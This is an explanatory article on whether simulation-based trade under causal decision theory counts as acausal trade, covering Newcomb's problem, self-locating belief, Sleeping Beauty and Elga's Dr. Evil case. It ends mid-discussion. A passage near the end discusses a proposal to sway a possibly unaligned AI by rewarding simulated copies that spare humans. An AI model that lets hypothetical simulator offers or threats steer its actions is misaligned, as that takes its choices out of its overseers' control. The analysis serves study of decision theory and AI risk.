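# Simulation-based trade under causal decision theory, and whether it is acausal trade

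## Causal decision theory, acausal trade and the claim that links them

Simulation-based trade is a hypothetical exchange between parties who cannot reach each other. One party, the simulator, runs copies of the other on a computer and rewards those copies for doing something the simulator wants. The original, or base copy, is not simulated but faces a choice that looks identical. If it cannot tell that it is the original, it may do what the simulated copies do in the hope of the same reward, which gives the simulator what it wanted in a place it cannot reach.

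Simulation-based trade matters mainly for its apparent implications for causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who are critics of CDT, call it probably the most popular variant of expected utility maximisation. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot affect each other. A follower of CDT would seem to have no reason to take part, since helping a partner out of reach brings about nothing in return. But a reward to a simulated copy is an ordinary causal effect of what that copy does, so some writers have concluded that CDT leaves room for acausal trade.

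### Three rules for choosing

An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given the act".

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability: she supposes she has learned that she will do a certain thing, and asks how good the world then looks. She should choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the best expected outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as choosing the act *a* that maximises

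E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

where V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. Their formula for CDT differs by one operator:

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the act directly, recomputes the probabilities of the act's effects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged, even those of things that reliably correlate with the act for some other reason. Weirich's (2024) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, draws the same contrast between efficacious acts and merely auspicious ones.

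Weirich also gives a formulation of CDT that David Lewis published in 1981, and it is the handier one for thinking about simulations:

EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent need not know which account is true. Lewis's formula lets the agent give some probability to an account on which its act changes nothing outside the room, and some to an account on which a simulator is watching and will reward it.

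Updateless decision theory (UDT) is younger. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces it to a post of 13 August 2009 by Wei Dai on LessWrong, a discussion forum, though Dai did not yet use the name. On this view an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in, a policy being a full mapping from possible observations to acts. In the later of the two versions that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out, the agent scores every mapping *f* by

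EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E ranges over possible histories of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the agent implemented *f*. The agent finds the best mapping once, and after that it only looks up what the mapping prescribes for whatever it sees.

### Newcomb's problem and the twins

Robert Nozick introduced the standard test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

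Their other case is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two players sit in separate rooms with no means of communication, and both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again, and with these payoffs one table serves for both:

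| The agent's act | Predictor foresaw one box, or twin cooperates | Predictor foresaw two boxes, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential reasoner lets the probabilities of the two columns depend on the row. In Newcomb's problem, if she takes one box, she has a 99% chance of the million, for an expected $990,000. If she takes both, she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an expected $11,000. She therefore takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same expected winnings for followers of EDT ($990,000) and CDT ($11,000). With exact twins, she expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she doesn't, so she cooperates.

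A causal reasoner assumes that her choice cannot affect what is already in the box or what her twin does. Let q be her probability that the million is in the box. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and the same reasoning leads her to defect against her twin. She accepts that one-boxers tend to leave richer, but replies that the problem rewards irrationality and that her choice did not cause her options to be limited to $0 and $1,000. Weirich reports this as the usual reply.

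A follower of UDT takes one box and cooperates. Choosing policies rather than acts does not by itself explain this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the twin's policy is not downstream of the agent's own in a physical causal model. An agent who picked her whole policy for its causal effects would therefore still defect. UDT gets its result because M(f, E) can vary with *f* where no causal path exists. In this respect, UDT treats consequences as EDT does, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*.

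EDT and UDT can recommend different actions once the agent has learned something. In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money. On heads it pays out a much larger sum, but only to an agent who would have handed over the money on tails. The agent sees tails. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, because paying now gains them nothing, while a follower of UDT pays, because paying on tails is part of the policy that looked best before the toss. According to the LessWrong entry, the refusals assume that the agent assigns no probability to being the predictor's simulation of her. If she assigns some, "CDT and EDT can reach the same conclusion as UDT". The argument about simulation-based trade rests on the same idea.

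### Acausal trade

The usual definition of acausal trade comes from an entry in the LessWrong wiki, which EA Forum (2020) credits to Joshua Fox and others and dates to March 2012. Each of two agents works out what the other wants and does it, and both are better off. The two "might have no way of communicating or affecting each other", and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The word "might" allows for cases where the agents can communicate or affect each other, but EA Forum's own definition excludes those cases.

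Fox and his co-authors trace the idea of acausal trade to attempts to justify cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrational" players cooperate because each expects the others to reason as he does, and Gary Drescher developed the idea for agents similar enough to infer one another's behavior from their own. Acausal trade does not require such similarity. The partners may have quite different goals, and each may have to estimate how likely a suitable partner is to exist. They must be able to predict each other well, because they cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each must also be able to do something worthwhile for the other.

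The entry's toy example has two agents, T, which values time, and S, which values space. Neither chooses where it will run. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent lands independently, with even odds, in a world rich in time or a world rich in space, and that a world is worth 10 units to the agent whose resource is plentiful there and 1 unit to the other. If both serve only themselves, T expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 units. If each works for the other whenever its world suits the other better, T expects ½ × 10 from the chance that it lands in a time-rich world and ½ × 10 from the chance that S does, for a total of 10 units.

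Suppose that T is in a world rich in space, and that S trades if and only if T does. Under UDT, T uses the world for S's purposes, because the policy of trading scores 10 and the policy of not trading scores 5.5. T also trades under EDT, because trading is evidence that S trades too, which is worth 5 units in expectation, while keeping the world is worth 1. Under CDT, T keeps the world, because its choice has no effect on what S does and keeping the world gains it one unit. CDT recommends taking the $1,000 in the transparent box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. This is why people usually take CDT to rule out acausal trade.

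Fox and his co-authors go further and call acausal trade a special case of UDT, or of relatives such as functional decision theory. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave one output or another. Fox and his co-authors argue that CDT treats the agent's algorithm as uncaused by the rest of the universe, whereas in UDT other factors shape the algorithm and others can reason about it, as a partner in acausal trade must. But they also say that a follower of UDT cooperates because her decision is strong evidence of what the other agent will do, and a follower of EDT could give the same reason. Acausal trade therefore looks less closely tied to updatelessness than the entry suggests. CDT rules out such trade because it gives no weight to a correlation that the act does not cause.

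### The claim and where it comes from

In May 2026, Tom Davidson argued in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that our world is just what a party interested in acausal trade would want to simulate, because civilisation will soon be able to lock in long-term deals. Even simulations that others ran for entertainment or social science, he argued, would yield information about who ends up with power and what they value, and parties interested in acausal trade would buy it. A sceptic replied that nobody can yet be very sure acausal trade is real, because nobody has a formal decision theory solid enough to derive it from.

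Davidson wrote that his understanding was that "even with CDT you can get sim-based trade", and added in brackets that he would "consider [it] a form of acausal trade". He thought that EDT and UDT both support acausal trade on a first pass, so it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow any one of the three theories. His remark about CDT is meant to make uncertainty about decision theory matter less. If the most popular causal theory supports acausal trade as its rivals do, a sceptic's objection that the contest between them is still open has little force. The sceptic was not persuaded, and replied that people are bad at surveying the space of possible theories. He said that for the first half century of the field, nobody thought updatelessness worth looking into.

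An earlier forum comment on Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* made the claim more bluntly. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* dates the post to April 2025. The post concerns the worry that an idealised reasoner that gives simpler hypotheses more weight might come to believe it lives in a simulation run by someone who wants to manipulate it. Wyeth held that a causal decision theorist will only "pay rent" to the universe it believes it is in, and will not trade acausally with others. The commenter called the intuition behind this "an enormous misconception by decision theorists". He wrote that CDT agents do not try to influence anyone acausally, but others can still influence them. In his example, an agent discovers that a typical alien civilisation has provably promised to run trillions of simulations of it and to reward each copy generously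 for doing what the civilisation wants. The agent works out that 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, so under CDT it should do what the aliens want.

The commenter narrowed the claim when pressed on his wording. He said this is the only kind of acausal trade possible for a CDT agent, because an outside party can change such an agent's incentives only by simulating it in a closed loop, where its behaviour directly causes what happens to it. This is more precise than Davidson's version, but it concedes a good deal, since T in the toy example still keeps its one unit unless somebody builds the loop.

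### Compliance, payment and the name

Both statements of the claim combine questions that can be separated. Whether the agent complies is a decision problem for one party under uncertainty, and has little to do with trade. The answer depends on the probability the agent assigns to being a simulated copy, on how the reward compares with what it would give up by complying, and on what it wants. An agent that cares only about events in the unsimulated world may have little use for a reward inside a simulation.

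The simulator's reasons for making the offer are separate from the agent's reasons for accepting it. Running copies and paying them uses up resources, while the benefit arises wherever the base copy is, and the payments have no effect there. The commenter's example doesn't address this because his aliens have already bound themselves to pay. A simulator that follows CDT seems to be in T's position, since it would be using resources for a benefit it cannot cause. An agent might therefore have excellent reason to accept an offer that nobody has reason to make. A simulator might also have evidential or updateless reasons to make the offer to a partner whose own reasons for accepting are entirely causal.

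A simulator affects its simulated copies but not the base copy, so whether the trade fits either wiki definition of acausal trade depends on which of them counts as the trading partner. Davidson presents the classification as his own judgement ("i'd consider"), and one reply in his thread suggested that simulations of our world might serve "just mundane trade" instead. Someone could accept his whole account of what the agent and the simulator would do and still not call the trade acausal.

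## Why a causal decision theorist who may be simulated would comply

The usual causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent chooses after the predictor has filled them. But suppose the predictor works by simulation. She runs a detailed copy of the agent in front of two simulated boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box only if the copy takes one box. If the copy could tell it was a copy, it would be a poor guide to the original's choice, so she has to give it the same evidence as the original. An agent who knows her method then cannot tell whether it is the original, choosing after she fills the boxes, or the copy, choosing before she does.

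CDT still tells the agent to ask what its act would cause. If it is the base copy, taking both boxes gains the base copy an extra $1,000. If it is the simulated copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the base copy's box. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out what the base copy receives in each case:

| The agent's act | Agent is the base copy, box full | Agent is the base copy, box empty | Agent is simulated, base copy takes one box | Agent is simulated, base copy takes both |
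|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column. The bottom row also shows that the gain from taking one box depends only on which copy the agent is, and not on what the other copy does. So if the agent wants the base copy to have the money, all it needs is a credence that it is the simulated copy. With a credence of 0.5, one-boxing is worth this much more than two-boxing:

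0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the same calculation in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the agent's credence that it is being simulated exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is far below even odds.

The agent influences either the prediction or its own payout, but not both. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories such as functional decision theory, on which one choice determines both the act and the prediction. An evidential reasoner also calculates a larger advantage for one-boxing than a causal reasoner does, because it treats its own one-boxing as evidence that the other copy one-boxes too. Neal puts the evidential advantage at $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy, and the causal advantage at $499,500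 for any R. He reconciles the two figures by noting that two copies face the decision. Each adds $499,500 in expectation by taking one box, for a total of $999,000.

### Where the argument comes from

A footnote in Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) mentions a paper he had written on the idea twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson independently reached the same conclusion in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He wanted to one-box while still believing that the future does not affect the past.

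Aaronson argues from the difficulty of prediction. Someone in front of the boxes can base the choice on anything. His narrator drifts into childhood memories, counts the letters in a few of the names that come up, gets an odd number and settles on one box. To foresee that choice reliably, a predictor has to reproduce the memories and the drifting as well. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", meaning that whoever can do it can predict everything else about you, and he concludes that such a predictor is running another copy of you. Readers of the post doubted that predicting one choice requires so much. Their doubt matters for predictors who do not simulate, but it does not affect cases where the agent knows that the predictor simulates.

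David Lewis came close to this argument in 1979, when he wrote that simulation is the best example of a process that could predict a choice and imagined someone making a replica of him and watching what it did. Neal finds it strange that neither Lewis nor others who described such predictors noticed that the chooser might be the replica. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, also leaves out this possibility. In his causal graph, the agent's act has no path to the contents of the box, and he treats a simulation's action as causally independent of the agent's own. That is right for an agent who knows it is not the simulation, but Neal's agent doesn't know this, so it has to give some weight to a graph in which its act comes before the prediction.

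### Whether this is still causal decision theory

A mathematics student also found the argument independently and posted it on LessWrong as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. One commenter objected that it is an axiom of CDT that a choice cannot affect the past, so any theory that recommends one-boxing here is no longer CDT. On this view, simulation is just another form of backward causation, because it ties the agent's present decision to something the predictor observed earlier.

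The student answered by describing the events in order. The predictor scans Agent A and creates Agent B, a simulation. B chooses, the predictor fills the boxes accordingly, and then A chooses. Only B's choice affects the boxes, and no influence runs backward in time. Backward causation seems to occur because neither agent knows whether it is A or B.

A defender of the post added that nobody has to treat the two decisions as entangled, since A and B are two people making separate decisions that will probably match if the simulation is good. Not knowing which person in a story you are is also ordinary. Someone may know from family lore that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has already decided. A resident may write to a council that might already have voted because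 she thinks the chance that the vote is still open justifies a letter, not because she hopes to change a past vote.

These replies answer the backward causation objection, but they make the recommendation depend entirely on the agent not knowing whether it is simulated. An agent who learned that it was the base copy would go back to taking both boxes. This affects whether the trade is acausal, but not whether an agent who doesn't know which copy it is has a causal reason to comply.

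Another objection is that the argument changes the problem. In the standard version, participants know the whole set-up, including that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that an agent unsure whether it is simulated may break this condition. If so, he says, no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible, because he thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating people. He recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistics about people and one box when she simulates them, and he regards both answers as plain CDT. The dispute over what counts as Newcomb's problem hardly matters for trade, because an offer from a simulator does not come with a guarantee that the agent is the original.

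The student also applied the reasoning to counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays a prize of $1,000,000 on heads. He supposed that the predictor runs the simulation only on heads. An agent who assigns a 50% chance to being that simulation has an expected gain from agreeing of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950.

### The trade version

In simulation-based trade, a simulator replaces the predictor, and each simulated copy receives a reward for its own act. Let c be what the base copy loses by complying, r what a simulated copy gains by complying, and p the agent's credence that it is a simulated copy. The expected gain from complying is

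p × r − (1 − p) × c

so a follower of CDT complies when p × r exceeds (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p being greater than c / (c + r).

In the toy example of acausal trade, agent T kept its space-rich world under CDT. That world is worth 1 unit to T. Now suppose that T's partner runs copies of T in what looks like the same situation and gives each copy that hands over its world a reward worth 10 units. Then c = 1 and r = 10, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At p = 0.5, complying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units more than refusing. At p = 0.05, it is worth 0.45 units less, so T keeps its world.

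If the agent has a high credence that it is simulated, a small reward is enough to make it comply. In the forum example of the aliens, if the agent sets p to 0.999 to match the share of its copies that are simulated, any reward above c/999 is enough. The number of copies can affect the decision through p, but how the agent should set p is a separate and disputed question.

Here r must be the reward minus the value, to the simulated copy, of anything it gives up inside the simulation by complying. p must be the agent's credence that it is a copy that this simulator will reward for complying. Someone who simulates the agent for entertainment, as in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, makes it more likely that the agent is simulated but gives it no reason to comply unless she also rewards compliance.

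Each copy of T complies because of what complying may cause for itself. T does not have to believe that its choice influences the base copy, or even that its choice is evidence about the base copy. The base copy makes the same calculation, so it also complies. It loses c and receives nothing, although complying was a good bet given its information.

Paying each copy for its own act also avoids a difficulty that arises when a predictor pools several simulations. Neal considers one who runs three and goes by the majority. The agent now has a 1/4 chance of being the base copy, and a simulated copy's choice matters only if the other two disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability q, the causal advantage of taking one box is

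−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2q(1 − q) × $1,000,000

An agent who is certain that the others will take one box (q = 1) loses $250 in expectation by joining them, since a third vote changes nothing. Neal finds a stable solution in which each copy takes one box with probability about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. His formula also gives −$250 at q = 0, so copies that all expect one another to take both boxes have no reason to switch to one. If a simulator rewarded her copies only when most of them complied, copies that all expected one another to refuse would likewise have no reason to comply.

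### What the agent has to care about

The Newcomb calculation depends on the assumption that a simulated copy wants the base copy to have the money. The simulated copy receives nothing itself, and the predictor will presumably shut it down once it has chosen. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, the $1,000,000 term disappears, and taking one box has an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. Neal agrees that CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

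However, he thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being that thinks almost exactly as the base copy does and is never sure that it isn't the base copy. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. He argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about the present "me" would not care about his future self either. This argument seems to overlook that a selfish person can care about his future self because he expects to become that person, whereas a simulated copy does not expect to become the base copy. Decision theory also normally takes an agent's preferences as given, so a defender of CDT cannot require the simulated copy to care about the base copy.

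Other versions of the argument need the same assumption. Aaronson told a reader that the goal is, by assumption, to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he described the two copies as "tethered together" with common interests. The student on LessWrong admitted that his theory might fail at this assumption. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* offers a better solution, which is that the agent may have meant to give the money to charity all along. Copies with an impersonal aim like this don't need to care about each other.

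The simulator gives the reward to the simulated copy, so a selfish agent that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has reason to comply. In this respect, the causal case for the trade is stronger than the one for one-boxing. The simulator has to keep the copy running long enough to enjoy the reward, which Newcomb's predictor doesn't need to do.

An agent that values only what happens in unsimulated reality does the reverse. It takes one box, because the money goes to the base copy, who is not simulated. But a reward inside a simulation is worth nothing to it, so r = 0 and complying can only lose it c. It therefore refuses at any credence in being simulated short of certainty, as though it were sure of being the base copy. Many agents may fall somewhere in between. If T counted simulated goods at a tenth of their unsimulated value, the reward of 10 units would be worth 1, and the threshold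 would rise from 1/11 to 1/2.

A simulator who wants to trade with a reality-bound agent has to reward it outside the simulation. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible in unsimulated reality. The simulator can watch the copy and, if it complies, make real paperclips in her own world. The copy's act then causes something the agent values, so the compliance condition applies again, with r measured in those paperclips. This works only if the agent cares about paperclips wherever they are in unsimulated reality. If it cares only about the part where the base copy lives, the simulator cannot reward it, because she cannot affect that part. Newcomb's predictor doesn't have this problem, because she lives in the same world as the base copy.

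### The premises

The compliance condition is simple arithmetic, and whether it ever gives an agent reason to comply depends on four premises.

- The agent cannot distinguish its situation as the base copy from its situation as a simulated copy. A note on the website of Constructor Theory, a research programme in physics, points out that if one copy knew which it was, the two would know different things and the simulation would not be perfect. Neal doubts that anyone could copy a human exactly, since quantum physics forbids duplicating an unknown state without disturbing it, but he thinks it would be easy to duplicate an artificial intelligence on a digital computer. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation is conscious. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences can infer from her own that she isn't one.
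- The agent's credence that it is a simulated copy exceeds c / (c + r). This takes more than the bare possibility of simulation, unless the reward is enormous compared with the cost.
- Some simulator wants this particular act and will pay for it in a form the agent values. The agent also has to be able to work out which act she wants, although she cannot send a message to the base copy. Neal sets aside the possibility that the participant and the money do not exist at all, and says this worry would loom large in practice.
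- Nothing gives the agent a stronger incentive to do otherwise. The condition counts one simulator and one cost, but another simulator might reward refusal, and the agent would then have to weigh the two offers against each other.

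## How likely the agent should think it is that it is simulated

Under CDT, the agent complies if its credence p that it is a simulated copy exceeds c / (c + r). To estimate p, it has to judge what the world is like, including whether a simulator exists who would reward this act and how many copies she runs. It also needs a belief about which of the copies it is. This is a self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as a belief about one's position in the world rather than about how the world is. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Similarly, an agent could know exactly how many copies a simulator was running and still not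 know which one it was.

### Sleeping Beauty and the 75% predictor

Philosophers test rules for self-locating belief on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, and every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

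Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty's credence on Sunday was 1/2 and she has since learned only that she is awake, which she already knew would happen at least once. Thirders answer 1/3 because a third of Beauty's wakings follow heads. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that the answer depends on whether there are rules of rationality about how a person's beliefs should relate to her earlier beliefs. Such a rule could give Beauty a reason to keep Sunday's 1/2, and Schwarz finds halfing the most plausible answer if there are such rules and thirding if there are none. Others argue that someone who rejects these rules should be a halfer, so knowing whether the rules exist might not be enough to decide between halfing and thirding.

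Cooper and colleagues apply the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. She tosses a fair coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent once and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. She is therefore right half the time on heads and always on tails, which averages to 75%. Counting the simulation, the agent faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails.

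| Where the agent might be | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, base copy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, base copy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, simulated copy | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers give tails a credence of 1/2, and thirders give it 2/3. Both split that credence evenly between the two copies in the tails world, so the agent's credence that it is simulated is 1/4 for a halfer and 1/3 for a thirder.

With the usual prizes, and an agent that wants the base copy to have the money, being a halfer or a thirder makes no difference to what the agent does. For a halfer, taking one box is worth ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250 more than taking both. For a thirder, it is worth about $332,667 more. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, the halfer calculates ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000 and takes both boxes, while the thirder gets about +$66,667 and takes one. Before the coin toss,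 a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $650,000, so the causal halfer has chosen the worse policy. The thirder's better choice is in line with a general result about thirding that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997.

### Many copies

Now let q be the agent's prior probability that a simulator exists who will reward compliance, and n the number of copies she runs beside the one base copy. Without a simulator there is one copy, and with her there are n + 1. A thirder sets her credence in a position equal to the expected number of copies in that position divided by the expected number of copies overall. The expected number of simulated copies is qn. The expected number overall is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (n + 1), which simplifies to 1 + qn. So for a thirder

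p = qn / (1 + qn)

A halfer leaves the simulator's probability at q and divides it evenly among the n + 1 copies in that world, n of which are simulated:

p = qn / (n + 1)

When q = 1/2 and n = 1, p is 1/3 for the thirder and 1/4 for the halfer, the same as with the 75% predictor. As n grows, the thirder's p approaches 1, but the halfer's p never exceeds q.

Suppose q = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000. The thirder's credence that she is simulated is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, and the halfer's is just under 0.01. If complying gains an agent 10 units when she is simulated and loses her 1 unit when she is not, she should comply if her credence is above 1/11. The thirder complies, for an expected gain of almost 10 units. The halfer refuses, because complying would lose her about 0.89 units in expectation. They decide differently even though they have the same evidence and values and agree about how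 likely the simulator is.

The next table keeps q at 0.01 and the cost at 1 unit, and gives the reward per copy that the simulator must exceed.

| Copies run | Thirder's p | Reward a thirder needs | Halfer's p | Reward a halfer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.0050 | 199 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 10 | 0.0091 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.00999 | 99.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 99.0 |

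A simulator can persuade a thirder by running more copies. With a halfer, the first copy raises p to half its maximum, so more copies can at most double it. Beyond that, the simulator has to offer a larger reward or give the agent a reason to raise q.

The thirder's condition for complying reduces to q × n × r > c, so only the total payment, n × r, matters to her. Here that total has to exceed 100 units, whether it goes to one copy or a million. The total needed to persuade a halfer grows from 199 units for one copy to about 99 million units for a million copies. A simulator who didn't know which rule the agent followed would do best to run a single copy and pay it a little over 199 units.

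This bears on a disagreement about how to design such an offer. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposed that a future humanity reward simulated AIs that leave people alive. Nate Soares replied in the comments that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Matolcsi agreed that it doesn't matter to an ideal expected utility maximiser, which would value a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each the same as one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. He still preferred a million simulations, because the first powerful AIs might not reason that way and might be swayed by a high probability of being simulated.

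That preference makes sense for an AI that gets little extra value from planets after the first few. For a causal halfer who values every planet equally, it makes the offer less persuasive. Suppose complying costs the base copy one planet. If the simulator would run a million copies and pay each ten planets, she complies only if q exceeds about 1/11. If it would run a single copy and pay it ten million planets, she complies if q exceeds about 1/5,000,000.

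Thirders face the problem that any story about a simulator, however far-fetched, could dominate their decisions if it mentioned enough copies. If q is one in a trillion and n is a quadrillion, a thirder is 99.9% confident that she is simulated. She can avoid this only if q falls as n rises. If a story with ten times as many copies is ten times less probable, qn stays the same and the simulator gains nothing from the extra copies. Whether q falls that fast depends on what the agent believes about simulators' resources, and the thirder rule doesn't ensure it.

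Halfers and thirders agree when the agent is sure that the simulator exists, because both formulas give n / (n + 1) at q = 1. This covers the forum example of the aliens, who had provably promised to run their simulations. In such cases, the agent needs only the principle that it should divide its credence evenly among the copies in a single world.

### Dr. Evil

The best-known defence of that principle is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), which is also an early example of a philosopher arguing that someone should comply because they might be a duplicate. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base, and that Dup's experiences match his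 at every moment, including as he reads the message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

The Force is in the simulator's position, except that it makes a threat rather than an offer of trade. It cannot harm Dr. Evil himself, but whoever reads the message may be Dup, and if he is, surrendering causes him to escape torture. Elga concludes that he should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being Dup, and should surrender because the evil plans aren't worth the risk. In the compliance condition, p is 1/2, so he should surrender if torture is worse for him than giving up his plans.

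Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't use his memories to establish that he is Dr. Evil, because he knows that Dup has the same memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, when he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't infer the time from this because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life without trusting that the life was his own.

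Elga gets from uncertainty to exactly one half by defending a principle he calls Indifference, which is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Elga rejects the much stronger claim that any two indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence, even in different possible worlds, because it would commit a person to thinking she is as likely as not to be a brain in a vat. Since Indifference applies only within a single possible world, it places no constraint on q, and halfers and thirders can both accept it.

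Elga's argument for Indifference concerns a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about the credences of whoever wakes:

1. P(heads) = 0.1
2. P(heads | I am Al) = 0.1
3. P(heads | heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1

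Claims 2 and 3 together imply that "tails and I am Al" is as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". Tails has a probability of 0.9, so each gets 0.45. By claim 2, "heads and I am Al" is a ninth as probable as "tails and I am Al", so it gets 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". The total probability of being Al is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

Claim 3 needs the most support. Elga argues for it with a variant he calls Coma, in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga thinks this person has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would become confident that the coin landed heads, but Al could have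 foreseen the night before that whoever woke would reason that way.

### Whether the even split is justified

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects claim 3. He also doubts claim 2, but concentrates on Coma. His objection uses a distinction between risk and uncertainty that he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Keynes thought that something like the price of copper twenty years ahead was uncertain, meaning that there was no basis for assigning any particular probability. Weatherson thinks that whether one is Al or the duplicate is uncertain in this sense, and that Elga treats it as a risk.

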